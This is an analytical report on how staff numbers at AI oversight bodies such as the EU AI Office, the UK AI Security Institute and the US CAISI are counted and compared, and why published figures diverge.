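# Counting technical staff at AI oversight bodies: definitions, published figures and comparability

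## What a count of technical staff has to decide

A count of technical staff is the number of scientists, engineers and similar specialists who work at a public body. People often use such counts to judge whether a government can oversee advanced AI, since testing a new model or checking a developer's safety claims requires staff who understand the technology. In this report, oversight bodies are public bodies that either enforce AI rules or test AI models for government. They publish staff numbers in annual reports, on web pages and in replies to parliaments, but they share no standard for doing so. Two figures for the same team can therefore differ even when both are reported honestly.

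Two figures for the size of the same European Union unit differed in the summer of 2026. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Its AI Safety unit deals with the risks of the most advanced ones. In June the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In late July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) put the number at 36. Both figures could be right, since a few people may have left in between, or one figure may include people on loan from other employers. Outsiders cannot tell why the figures differ because neither was published with a rule for who was counted.

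### The bodies, and who wants the number

The AI Office is a regulator that, since 2 August 2026, has had the power to demand documents from developers, request access to their models and evaluate them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This work needs lawyers as well as engineers. The European Commission says on a web page that the office has more than 125 staff, including technology specialists, administrative assistants, lawyers, policy specialists and economists.

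The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) tests models but has no such powers. It has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers, according to the annual report of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The nearest US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the federal standards agency. A testing institute has less legal casework than a regulator, so technical people probably make up a larger share of its staff.

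National authorities in the EU's member states form a much larger and less visible group. Under the AI Act, each state must name at least one authority to watch over the AI products on its market and at least one to oversee the organisations that certify them. The law, as reproduced in *Article 70* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires "a sufficient number of personnel permanently available" with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and several other subjects. It sets no minimum number or unit of measure and does not define technical staff. States must reassess their needs every year and report on their resources to the Commission every two years. The Commission asked for the first of these reports in June 2025, in the letter *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*. It requested "the status" of financial and human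 resources and an assessment of their adequacy, and left each state to decide whether to count people, full-time jobs or posts.

Legislators ask for numbers because they have to judge whether a law they passed is enforceable. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, the Polish MEP who received the June reply, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. In May, five MEPs from several political groups warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks. Staff numbers can also serve as targets. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

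For journalists, a staff figure is one of the few hard facts available about a body that works mostly in private. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* used staff and recruitment figures to follow the office's growth. A September 2026 New York Times article, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, mentioned the AI Safety unit's size when describing know-how that was still being built up. The bodies and their parent departments also use staff figures to show progress. DSIT, for example, listed AISI's growth to "over a 100 technical staff" among the year's achievements. A body under criticism has reason to choose the widest count it can defend, while its critics have reason to choose the narrowest.

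### Five decisions

Anyone counting technical staff has to decide which organisation to cover, what unit to use, which day the count refers to, who counts as technical and who counts as staff. Published figures rarely come with all five answers.

Where the organisational boundary is drawn can change a figure more than anything else. In mid-2026 the whole AI Office had more than 140 staff. The two units that do most of the enforcement, AI Safety and the unit for regulation and compliance, had 71 between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. AI Safety alone had about half of those. Any of these three figures could be reported as the number of people policing AI for Europe. Comparisons go wrong most easily when they draw the boundary differently for each body. An appeal in the European Business Review, from about early 2025, compared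 some 30 AI Office staff working on the AI Act with more than 150 at the whole UK institute and concluded that the UK had five times the capacity. Comparing the AI Office's full staff of about 85 with the same 150 gives a ratio below two. That comparison isn't obviously fairer, since the office also has staff who promote AI research and innovation.

The boundaries of a unit also change over time. In October 2025, a member of parliament asked for the staffing of a UK government unit on responsible AI across several years. The minister could supply only one figure, 32.9 full-time equivalents at the end of March 2024 (Murray, 2025, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*). A year earlier, the unit had a different name and belonged to a different department. By the time of the question, DSIT had disbanded it and spread its functions across other teams.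 It is unclear whether more or fewer people were doing the work by then.

A count of staff can use either headcount or full-time equivalent (FTE). **Headcount** is the number of people working at a body on a given date, whether full-time or part-time. **FTE** measures staff in full-time jobs, so someone who works three days a week counts as 0.6 (Institute for Government, *Whitehall Monitor 2026*, 2026). In March 2026 the UK civil service had a headcount of 558,000 and an FTE of 524,000, a gap of about 6%. A figure's label is a poor guide to which measure it uses. For example, Markson (2026), in *Civil service headcount rises to 524,000*, gives the FTE figure in the headline and calls it "full-time equivalent headcount" in the text.

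An **authorised post** is a job the body may fill, whether or not anyone holds it yet. EU agencies publish tables of these posts. The *Draft Establishment Plan 2024* (2023) of EMSA, the EU's maritime safety agency, shows 147 temporary posts for administrators (the higher of its two staff categories) occupied in 2022 and 149 authorised for 2023. According to a footnote, the "occupied" column also includes one person in another category who had only accepted an offer. The numbers of posts and people are close at a settled agency like EMSA but can differ widely at a new body.

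The date of a count matters most for bodies that are growing. Britain's annual civil service statistics are a snapshot of 31 March, published about 16 weeks later. According to the Cabinet Office's *Quality and Methodology Information for Civil Service Statistics 2026* (2026), someone who leaves on 31 March still counts as in post, while new arrivals can be slow to appear in personnel systems. These effects make little difference to the total for the whole civil service. But the AI Office grew from about 85 staff in early 2025 to more than 140 in June 2026, or roughly three people a month. At that rate, a figure four months old would be too low by about a dozen people.

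The next decision is who counts as technical. A title-based definition uses job title, occupational code or unit, while a skill-based definition uses what people can do, as shown by their tasks, qualifications, tests or listed skills. The UK statistics record a person's profession by their post, whatever their qualifications, so a physicist in a policy job counts under policy. In its June reply, the Commission instead described the staff themselves, saying that most of the AI Safety unit had "technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity". Cybersecurity expertise is relevant because cyberattacks are among the risks the unit handles, but it does not make someone a machine-learning expert. That narrower term means a person who can build, train or evaluate machine-learning models.

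Finally, anyone counting technical staff has to decide who is staff. The Cabinet Office counts people who have an employment contract and are on the payroll, including those on fixed-term and casual contracts. It leaves out the self-employed, agency workers and anyone on unpaid leave. UK departments also publish monthly figures that, under the government's guidance *How to publish workforce management information*, cover "payroll and non-payroll staff", so one department can have two correct totals for the same month. The choice affects figures for oversight bodies that borrow or hire in expertise. A secondee is lent by another employer and usually remains that employer's employee. A contractor is a person or firm that works under a commercial contract and is not on the payroll. A contract agent, in EU usage, is an employee on a fixed-term contract, not a permanent official. Contract agents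 are on the payroll, but a count made from the table of authorised posts will miss those whose jobs are outside it.

The Cabinet Office warns that workforce figures in parliamentary answers and freedom-of-information replies may not match its statistics because of differences in "timing, coverage and scope".

### An invented team of twenty

Suppose a small testing unit has 20 people on the day of the count.

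| People | Job | On the payroll | Technical background | Machine-learning expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Machine-learning researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Software engineer (two work half time) | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Policy officer who used to work in cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Machine-learning researcher on loan from a university | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Lawyer, administrator or other policy officer | Yes | No | No |

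The unit could truthfully report 15, 12, 10 or 6 technical staff, depending on the definition. Fifteen people have a technical background. Twelve of them have a technical job title, because the three former cybersecurity specialists are formally policy officers. Excluding the two university researchers, who are not on the payroll, leaves ten, of whom six are machine-learning experts.

All four figures are headcounts. The ten staff count as nine full-time equivalents (FTE) because two of the engineers work half time. If the unit had permission to hire four more engineers, it could report 14 authorised technical posts.

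The spread between these counts makes it hard to compare two bodies, and it can also mislead readers about a single body. If the unit published the payroll figure of 10 one year and the background figure of 15 the next, it would appear to have grown by half even if it had hired no one.

### Posts and people at the UK's AI incubator

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) is a UK government team that builds AI tools for public services. It has no oversight role, but its published figures show how posts come to be reported as people when figures are repeated. The government launched it in November 2023 with 30 employees and in February 2024 promised 70.

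In July 2024 a member of parliament asked for the current and planned "full-time equivalent headcount" of the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI). That phrase combines two measures. The minister, Clark (2024), replied on 3 September in *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* that i.AI was still recruiting to fill an "agreed full-time headcount of 70 staff" and that the "current equivalent headcount is 43". Neither phrase is a standard term, but both figures are probably full-time equivalents (FTE), since Clark's second answer (2024), given in October and also titled *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, described the target as "70FTE". It also said that recruitment had paused for the pre-election period. Between the two answers, *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT* (Trendall, 2024) reported the 43 as "more than 40 staff" and the 70 as an intended "permanent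 headcount", although Clark had not mentioned permanence.

The gap between the team's actual size of 43 and its target of 70 matters more than the wording. Anyone who took the target for the size of the team in September 2024 would have overstated it by more than 60%. i.AI still had only 46 employees at the start of June 2025, according to Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report. If the 43 was FTE and the 46 a headcount, the team may not have grown at all, since a few part-time staff would account for the difference. The team spent £5 million of its £12 million budget for the year to March 2025. DSIT attributed the underspend mainly to delays in recruitment, though it rejected claims of hiring problems.

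By July 2026 the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence described itself on its web page as a unit of "~60". That figure includes designers, product and delivery staff, operations staff and civil service strategists, but the web page lists "expert engineers" first, so a hurried reader could easily think the unit has 60 engineers.

### What the number can stand for

At best, a count of technical staff measures how many people are available to do the work. The Cabinet Office calls FTE a better indicator of "total labour input" than headcount, but neither figure distinguishes a team that finds serious flaws in models from one of the same size that misses them. Some bodies try to convey quality by adding up their staff's years of experience, though this measure also has problems.

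Staff also need access to models and enough computing power to test them. In the months before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, the office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some of the most advanced models, including Mythos, The Next Web reported. Hiring ten more engineers would not have gotten them that access. Large-scale tests also take a great deal of computing power, which no staff table shows.

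## Personnel records: job titles, occupational codes and skill-based definitions

Government personnel records are the most direct source for a count of technical staff, because they cover everyone on the payroll and personnel officers have already classified the jobs by occupation. Adding up the staff in expert occupations gives a count of experts, but the count is only as accurate as the classification, which is poor for AI researchers. For example, CAISI, the US centre that tests AI models, has recruited researchers under the same job code as the people who run federal computer networks.

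### How a federal job gets its code

Every job in the US civil service has a grade, an occupational series and a title, according to the careers guide Go Government. An **occupational series** is a family of similar jobs with a four-digit code, such as 0610 for nurses. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, defines the series and sets the rules for assigning them. The data standard in OPM's *Occupation* defines an employee's occupation as their occupational series.

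A job's occupational code usually depends on the work, not on who holds the job. Under OPM's *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance* (Hinton, 2024), a personnel specialist looks at the main duties and the most important knowledge they require. If these don't settle the code, the specialist also considers why the job exists, what the organisation does and which occupation supplies the best applicants. But when a job fits two or more professional series, the code follows the qualifications of the person hired. A computer scientist and a data scientist could therefore do identical work and appear in different rows of a staff table.

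OPM also prescribes official titles, which agencies must use in personnel documents, but they may use any title they like elsewhere. For example, NIST's staff page *Jodi Casabianca (Fed)* (2026) gives the title "Research Scientist" at CAISI but no occupational code. Counts from web pages and counts from personnel records may therefore use different titles for the same people.

Three series matter most for AI work.

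| Code | Series | OPM category | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1550 | Computer science | Professional | Applying or researching computer science methods |
| 1560 | Data science | Professional | Extracting findings from large and varied data sets |
| 2210 | IT management | Administrative | Running and securing networks, databases and software; user support |

"Professional" work here means work that requires knowledge people normally gain through a degree in the field, whereas administrative work depends more on experience and general analytical ability. OPM acknowledges in its standard for IT jobs that the two can be hard to tell apart because they share some tasks. The series definition in OPM's *Computer Science Series 1550* covers research into computer science methods, and the older standard, *Computer Science Series, GS-1550* (1988), reserves the code for jobs where professional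 computer science knowledge is the paramount requirement. A machine-learning research job could plausibly meet that test, but it could also fit data science, which has been a separate series only since OPM's *Data Science Series, 1560* (2021). Go Government lists "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" as keywords for that series, so an outsider looking for AI experts would probably start there.

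The federal category called "technical" can mislead anyone counting technical staff, because it covers skilled support work, such as that of an engineering technician, and is separate from the professional and administrative categories. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) lists 321 professional, 26 administrative and 14 technical hires at the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, between early October 2025 and early January 2026. Any AI researcher who joined NIST in those months as an IT specialist would be among the 26 administrative hires.

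### The CAISI job advertisement

In December 2025 NIST invited applications for an "AI Research Scientist (IT Specialist)" on CAISI's Applied Systems team, with a salary of $120,579 to $195,200. The official title was "IT Specialist (AI)" and the occupational code was 2210, but the duties in NIST's notice, *Apply on USAJobs*, are those of a researcher. They include designing scientifically sound evaluations of AI systems, finding out where systems fail in real workplaces, and improving benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

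That code came with its own entry requirements. In a full announcement for a research scientist on the same team, NIST listed OPM's basic requirements for IT jobs, which are IT-related experience demonstrating attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. Only the further requirements showed what the job was. Applicants needed at least a year of specialised experience, including an advanced understanding of generative AI models and a record of peer-reviewed research. They could not qualify through education, so a doctorate in machine learning would not have been enough by itself.

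Other advertisements used the same code. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had advertised for an "IT Specialist (AI)", whose duties NIST described as evaluating the capability and trustworthiness of AI models. The job site FreshGovJobs carries a CAISI advertisement under 2210 for a scientist to work on biological AI models. Another advertisement there, also under 2210, is for a "Member of Technical Staff", a title common at AI companies, to assess the most advanced models.

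CAISI has also advertised for a "computer scientist". According to the copy of the ad on FreshGovJobs, the hire would join the partnerships team and develop technical guidelines, and could qualify with a PhD instead of work experience. "Computer scientist" is the usual title in series 1550. If NIST used that code, a count limited to the computer science and data science series would include the person who writes guidelines but leave out the people who test frontier models.

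None of this shows that NIST broke the rules. An agency may consider where the best applicants come from when it picks a series, and the IT series lets it hire people on experience alone, which suits a field where some good engineers have no relevant degree. NIST also advertised the posts under direct-hire authority, a faster procedure for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. The code probably works well enough for recruitment, but it is a poor guide for counting researchers later.

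### Whether public data can separate CAISI from NIST

The United States publishes unusually detailed data on its civil servants. According to OPM's *Data Sources*, agencies submit personnel files every month, and OPM releases a snapshot of employees on the last day of the month. The snapshot includes people on unpaid leave, whom Britain's civil service statistics leave out. It omits the National Security Agency, the CIA and several other bodies. According to GAO, OPM put the data on a new website in January 2026 and added a tool for building custom tables in May. OPM's sample questions for users include how many IT specialists work in the federal government.

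The number at CAISI is harder to get. The *OPM Federal Workforce Data Portal*, an unofficial catalogue of the data files, describes the main columns in monthly files up to November 2025. It comes with a warning that it may contain errors, and it doesn't describe all 31 columns. The smallest organisational unit it lists is the "agency subelement", a bureau or sub-agency, of which there are 331. NIST is one of these, within the Department of Commerce, and CAISI is a centre inside NIST, one level below. The files can therefore show how many people at NIST have code 2210, but they mix CAISI's researchers with the staff who keep NIST's computers running. The "(AI)" after the official title would help to separate them, but the catalogue's main columns include the series and not the title.

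An outsider could instead try to identify CAISI staff by location. The December advertisement offered a choice of Washington or San Francisco, while NIST's headquarters are in Gaithersburg, Maryland, so NIST employees with code 2210 who work in California or the District of Columbia might well belong to CAISI. But this method would give a rough minimum at best, because about 48% of records in the files show no work location, for privacy reasons, and it would miss any CAISI staff based in Maryland.

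OPM also releases data in response to freedom-of-information requests, so one could ask for CAISI's staff by occupational series. Small groups raise a privacy problem there too. GAO replaces any group of ten or fewer employees with an asterisk in its tables, and a breakdown of CAISI by occupation would contain several groups of that size.

### What Congress asked for in 2020

The AI in Government Act of 2020, which became law on 27 December that year, gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) 18 months to identify the key skills for AI jobs and to create or update an occupational series for jobs whose primary duties relate to AI. In the same period, OPM had to estimate how many federal employees held AI-related positions at each agency and forecast the numbers two and five years ahead. The estimate was required "to the extent appropriate", according to the copy of the US Code on the website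 Syfert.

OPM missed the deadline in June 2022. In July 2023, it published a list of 43 general and 14 technical competencies. That December, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that OPM had neither created nor updated an occupational series for AI work. According to Federal News Network, GAO warned that agencies would probably have trouble identifying what AI positions required until OPM did so.

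According to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024), OPM told GAO that a single AI series would be "not conducive to individual agency needs and missions" and promised guidance on classifying AI jobs instead. The objection has some merit, because OPM found AI work in 29 series, in fields as different as medicine, accounting and human resources. A medical researcher who builds diagnostic models is still mainly a medical researcher, and moving that person to an AI series would make the count of medical researchers too low. Without a single series, however, an AI expert can have any of 29 codes, and most people with those codes do no AI work.

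The guidance came out in April 2024. In it Hinton lets agencies add "(AI)" to an official title and gives four conditions for calling a job AI work:

- The work fits OPM's definition of AI work.
- The employee does it regularly and continuously.
- It is a substantial part of the job, for instance at least 25% of the employee's time.
- The agency would require higher-level AI skills when hiring for the job.

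The guidance mixes title-based and skill-based definitions and is awkward to use for counting. The "(AI)" suffix in job titles is optional, and it is meant for people who do AI work most of the time, while the threshold for AI work is only a quarter of their time. An analyst who spends two days a week on machine learning does AI work under the guidance but shouldn't have "(AI)" in the title, so a count of suffixes would miss that analyst.

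The definition describes AI work as "designing and developing systems" that use techniques such as machine learning. Much of CAISI's work is testing systems that companies have designed and developed. NIST evidently considers this AI work, since it puts the suffix on its evaluators' titles, but a strict reader could disagree. The guidance's table of AI work roles also includes an attorney who advises on technology and cyber law, so a count based on that table would include lawyers as well as technical staff.

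By May 2024 OPM had estimated the number of AI staff and produced the forecasts, but GAO still listed its recommendation as open because the series had not changed. OPM handled the estimate separately from the guidance. In December 2025, more than three years after the deadline, NIST's advertisements for CAISI still placed AI researchers in the IT series with a suffix.

OPM now has fewer people to improve the system, as its headcount fell by 1,052, or 35%, between the end of 2024 and the end of March 2026, according to MeriTalk. MeriTalk also reported GAO's finding that 57% of those who left had at least 11 years of service. Agencies differ in how much they would use better data. OPM's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of its reviews for the 2024 fiscal year, reports that only 6 of 24 agencies already included AI in their workforce planning and another 10 were working on it.

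### AI talent in US defence job codes

The best-known attempt to find AI experts through federal codes is *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues, 2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The paper was meant to test the common complaint that the Department of Defense could not attract AI talent, and it argued that the department already had many AI experts but did not know where they were.

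Researchers interviewed 31 experts, 28 from the armed services and three from the Office of the Secretary of Defense. They used the interviews, earlier CSET research and job advertisements to list 12 civilian occupation codes likely to include AI talent. They then counted everyone with those codes in OPM's data for 2016 to 2020. The 2020 total was about 157,000, roughly 20% of the Department of Defense's 770,000 civilian employees. It had grown by 12% in four years, compared with 8% for the civilian workforce as a whole.

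The figure of 157,000 covers everyone in the listed occupations, whether or not they had AI expertise. The list included computer science, mathematics and operations research, but also mechanical engineering, contracting and purchasing. Gehlhaus and colleagues deliberately included the last two because they defined the AI workforce as the whole team needed to develop, buy and use AI tools. IT management was the largest group, at 5% of all the department's civilians. The researchers wrote that they could not state how many people in these occupations had AI expertise. If the share was 1%, there were about 1,600 experts, and if it was 10%, there were nearly 16,000.

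The total is not an upper limit either, since some people with AI skills work under codes that are not on the list. Every interviewee the researchers asked agreed that the department had more AI talent than it realised. This lends the main claim some support, but less than the unanimity suggests, because the researchers found interviewees through existing contacts and referrals from other interviewees, which tends to select people who think alike.

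The study also describes the Army's own search, which used software to pick out keywords from résumés, job descriptions, personnel files and code repositories. It identified a "data workforce" of about 27,000 soldiers and civilians. By CSET's figures, about 14% of the Army's 256,000 civilians, or around 36,000 people, worked in the 12 occupations. The search for skills therefore found fewer people than the count by occupational codes, even though it also covered soldiers. This suggests that many people on CSET's list had little to do with data or AI, although the gap is not an exact measure of error because "data workforce" and "AI workforce" are different categories.

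Two years later, *DOD's Emerging Digital Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Hodge and Rotner, 2023) widened the category to cover data, analytics and software as well as AI, to match the department's own planning. Anyone comparing the two studies' totals would have to separate growth in the workforce from the effect of the wider definition.

In December 2023, a second GAO report titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concluded that the department still could not fully identify its AI workforce or the positions that required AI skills. According to GAO, the department usually defines a workforce and then codes it in its data systems. It began to do so for AI in January 2024, when a memorandum directed the services to match positions to 11 data and AI roles, each with a three-digit code. Semper Admin Portal's *Data and AI Workforce Roles*, a guide for Marine Corps administrators, describes a Marine Corps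 order that defines 14 data roles and 7 AI roles of its own. The AI roles include a test and evaluation engineer, whose work is close to that of CAISI's staff, but also a product owner and a user interface designer.

### Article 70 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines the staff that national enforcement authorities need by their skills, without reference to job titles or degrees. Article 70, as adopted in 2024, requires expertise in subjects that include AI, data computing, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, along with knowledge of the relevant standards and legal requirements.

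It is unclear whether each person must meet the test or only the staff as a group. The group reading seems the only workable one, because hardly anyone has an in-depth understanding of both data computing and fundamental rights law. An authority could then satisfy the list with one specialist in each subject, and might have only one person who understands machine learning, or perhaps two if the cybersecurity specialist does as well. Depending on what counts as enough, an authority with 30 lawyers and one engineer could claim to comply, and so could one with the opposite mix.

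Member states had to submit their first reports on the authorities' resources by 2 August 2025. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, on which the member states sit. Article 70 does not require anyone to publish them. Publication would not by itself make the figures comparable, because states may choose their own units of measurement.

Some states had no authority to report on. The deadline for designating one was also 2 August 2025, and many states missed it, according to Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents product-testing and certification companies (Euronews, 2025). Late designation complicates counting as well as enforcement, because a government that gives the job to an existing telecoms or data protection regulator can report that regulator's engineers as AI staff from the first day, even if none of them have started working on AI.

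The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. The amendments affect which bodies need technical staff. According to a European Parliament summary, the AI Office now has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both. National authorities would otherwise have overseen many of these systems. The summary also says the Commission must give the AI Office "adequate human, financial and technical resources". Like "sufficient" in Article 70, "adequate" does not specify a number of staff.

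### Two kinds of misclassification

Counting staff by occupational code can miss experts and include people who aren't experts. For example, an analyst might estimate how many machine-learning experts a US agency employs by counting everyone in the computer science (1550) and data science (1560) series. That count could leave out experts classified in other series and include staff in these two who aren't machine-learning experts.

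| | Code 1550 or 1560 | Any other code |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine-learning expert** | Correctly counted: a computer scientist who evaluates AI models | Missed: a CAISI researcher with the title "IT Specialist (AI)" |
| **Not a machine-learning expert** | Wrongly included: a computer scientist who works on data storage | Correctly left out: an IT specialist who runs the office network |

The count equals the true number of experts, minus those missed, plus those wrongly included. Adding occupational code 2210 would capture a CAISI researcher classified under it, but also network specialists. At most agencies, people who run networks and support users far outnumber AI researchers, so the wider count would probably be less accurate than the narrow one. CSET's study used a wide definition for the defence department and counted a fifth of the civilian workforce.

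These errors can offset each other, so an agency that missed ten experts and wrongly included ten other people would publish the right total. That total would not help anyone decide whom to assign to an evaluation, and it could become inaccurate as soon as hiring patterns changed. The errors can also distort comparisons between countries. A US count based on professional series would leave out most of the CAISI researchers described above, while a European count of people with "technical backgrounds" would include cybersecurity specialists who have never trained a model. Comparing the two would make the US side look weaker than it is.

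Counting by skill avoids the problem of job codes but requires finding out what each person can do. The easiest way is to rely on what people write about themselves in résumés, staff surveys or LinkedIn profiles. The Army's keyword search, which depended partly on such material, would have missed an expert with an old résumé and included someone who had mentioned machine learning after a short course. Tests are more reliable, but each covers only certain skills. In 2021 the Air Force was planning to use a test of programming languages to label people with coding skills. The test would have identified programmers, only some of whom could evaluate an AI model.

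Any skill-based count also needs a threshold. OPM's threshold, a quarter of working time, is numerical, but it measures how much AI work someone does and not how well they do it. One authority could interpret "in-depth understanding", the wording in Article 70, as a doctorate, and another as a week's training. A small change in the threshold can change the total a lot, because many more people usually have some knowledge of machine learning than could design an evaluation.

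Skmills records also need more upkeep than occupational codes. A code stays with a job until someone reclassifies it, but a record of skills goes out of date when people learn something new, stop practising or leave. The list of skills may also need revision. OPM's 57 competencies date from July 2023, when AI agents were a minor concern, and CAISI now recruits people to write guidelines for them. A similar project in cybersecurity, a dashboard OPM launched in 2023 to give a government-wide picture of cyber staff, has had problems. By March 2026, GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) was calling for an evidence-based decision about the dashboard's future.

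A large employer could combine the two methods. It would use codes to divide the workforce into groups, test or interview a random sample from each, and apply the share of experts in each sample to the whole group. The samples would have to include people outside the obvious codes, since those codes miss some experts. Sampling this way would have turned CSET's figure of 157,000 into an estimate of AI expertise.

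Bodies as small as CAISI or the AI Office's safety unit can count their machine-learning experts without sampling. Team leaders know what their staff do and could mark the experts on a staff list in an afternoon, using a written definition of what an expert must be able to do. Outsiders would still have to trust the team leaders' judgement, but if the definition were published beside the total, they would at least know what was counted.

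## Official figures for the EU AI Office

The European Commission has released staff figures for the AI Office since before the office opened, but not as a regular series with a stated counting rule. The figures have appeared in meeting minutes, on a web page, in a budget document, in an answer to a member of the European Parliament and in officials' remarks to journalists. The early figures were planned staffing levels. Most of the later ones cover the whole office, where only about half the staff work on enforcement.

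### From a plan for 100 to a count of 145

The Commission announced the AI Office on 24 January 2024. Within days, it told member states' diplomats at a meeting that the office would need about 100 staff. It planned to recruit 80 from elsewhere and transfer 20 from its own departments. Kroet (2024), in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, took these figures from the minutes of the meeting. Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that wanted reassurance about staffing, because the Commission had no extra money for the office in the EU's long-term budget and intended to fund it from an existing digital programme.

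By 29 May the planned total had risen from 100 in February to 140, but the number of planned recruits had probably not grown. The February plan had 80 recruits and 20 existing staff. Euronews reported that the Commission still had to recruit some 80 of the 140. The other 60 or so were already in place, because the office was a reorganisation of an existing AI unit. The extra 40 therefore seem to be people who already worked for the Commission, although a few of the original 80 recruits could have arrived between the first hiring round in March and the end of May.

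The figure of 140 staff was a plan, which some readers would have missed. The Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) gave it as the number the office would have when it began work on 16 June, less than three weeks after the article appeared. In December the office still had only about 85 staff, according to the German MEP Axel Voss (2024, in *Getting serious about AI rules*).

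In March 2025 the European Commission's website still said the office "will employ" over 140 people. By the autumn the published figure was a count of more than 125. The lower figure does not mean the office shrank, because the earlier one described future staffing. The office grew by dozens of people that year.

"More than 125" is also a minimum, so it stays true as the office grows. The figure was still on the European Commission's *European AI Office* page in May 2026. A month later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave the Parliament a figure of more than 140. The office is unlikely to have added 15 people in between, so the web page was probably out of date.

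On the EU's open data portal, data.europa.eu, *The European AI Office* described a team of "more than 100 experts" in about mid-2025. The Commission's list of the office's staff includes administrative assistants, so "experts" almost certainly refers to all staff. An undated guide from EUbusiness says the office employs "more than 140 staff", which was false in 2024 but true by June 2026.

Transformer reported that in autumn 2025 the Commission planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought the office to at least 160 if nobody left. That November, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to recruit another 53. But at the end of July 2026 a Commission official put the total at 145, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).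 Transformer attributed the slow recruitment to pay, procedures that take months and the requirement that staff be EU citizens. The office took about two years to reach the size announced in May 2024.

| Date | Figure | What it covers | Plan or count | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | About 100 | Whole office | Plan | Commission, in minutes reported by Kroet |
| March and July 2024 | 27 | "Technology specialists" recruited in two rounds | Count of recruits | Transformer |
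| May 2024 | 140 | Whole office, including 80 still to recruit | Plan | Commission, via Euronews |
| March 2025 | Over 140 | Whole office, five units | Plan | European Commission website |
| About mid-2025 | More than 100 | Whole office, six units | Count | data.europa.eu |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole office | Count | Transformer |
| Autumn 2025 | 35 | Further recruits by the end of 2025 | Plan | AI Office, via Transformer |
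| November 2025 | 53 | Staff for new tasks | Plan | Bertuzzi |
| May 2026 | More than 125 | Whole office, six units | Count, probably old | European Commission website |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Whole office | Count | Virkkunen, via Pisonero Hernández |
| June 2026 | Over 40 | AI Safety unit | Count | Virkkunen, via Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | 36 | AI Safety unit | Count | The Next Web, no origin given |
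| 30 July 2026 | 145 | Whole office | Count | Commission official, via Soares |
| 30 July 2026 | 38 | AI Safety unit | Count | Commission official, via Soares |
| 30 July 2026 | 34 | Regulation and compliance unit | Count | Commission official, via Soares |
| 30 July 2026 | 38 | Additional posts | Plan, subject to the 2027 budget | Commission, via Soares |
| About 1 August 2026 | 71 | Both enforcement units | Count | Politis |
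| About 1 August 2026 | About 40 | Additional posts during 2027 | Plan | Commission, via Politis |
| September 2026 | About 40 | AI Safety unit | Count | New York Times, via Uuk |

### What the other units do

Two of the AI Office's six units do most of the enforcement. The AI Regulation and Compliance unit contributes to investigations and sanctions. The AI Safety unit looks for systemic risks in the most capable models and works on ways to test for and reduce them, according to Eunews (2024).

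The other four units mainly promote AI. Excellence in AI and Robotics funds research and coordinates GenAI4EU, a scheme to bring generative AI into European industry and public services. AI Innovation and Policy Coordination oversees the EU's AI strategy and encourages businesses to adopt AI, partly through "AI Factories" that give them computing power. AI for Societal Good handles international projects in fields such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis. AI in Health and Life Sciences, the newest unit, did not appear on the Commission's website in March 2025, but the office had six units by about the middle of that year. To support this kind of work, the Commission invests over €1 billion a year in AI research, development and innovation, according to data.europa.eu.

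The office also does diplomatic work. OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) describes the office's mandate as "broader than enforcement alone" and notes that it represents the Commission in forums such as the G7 and G20.

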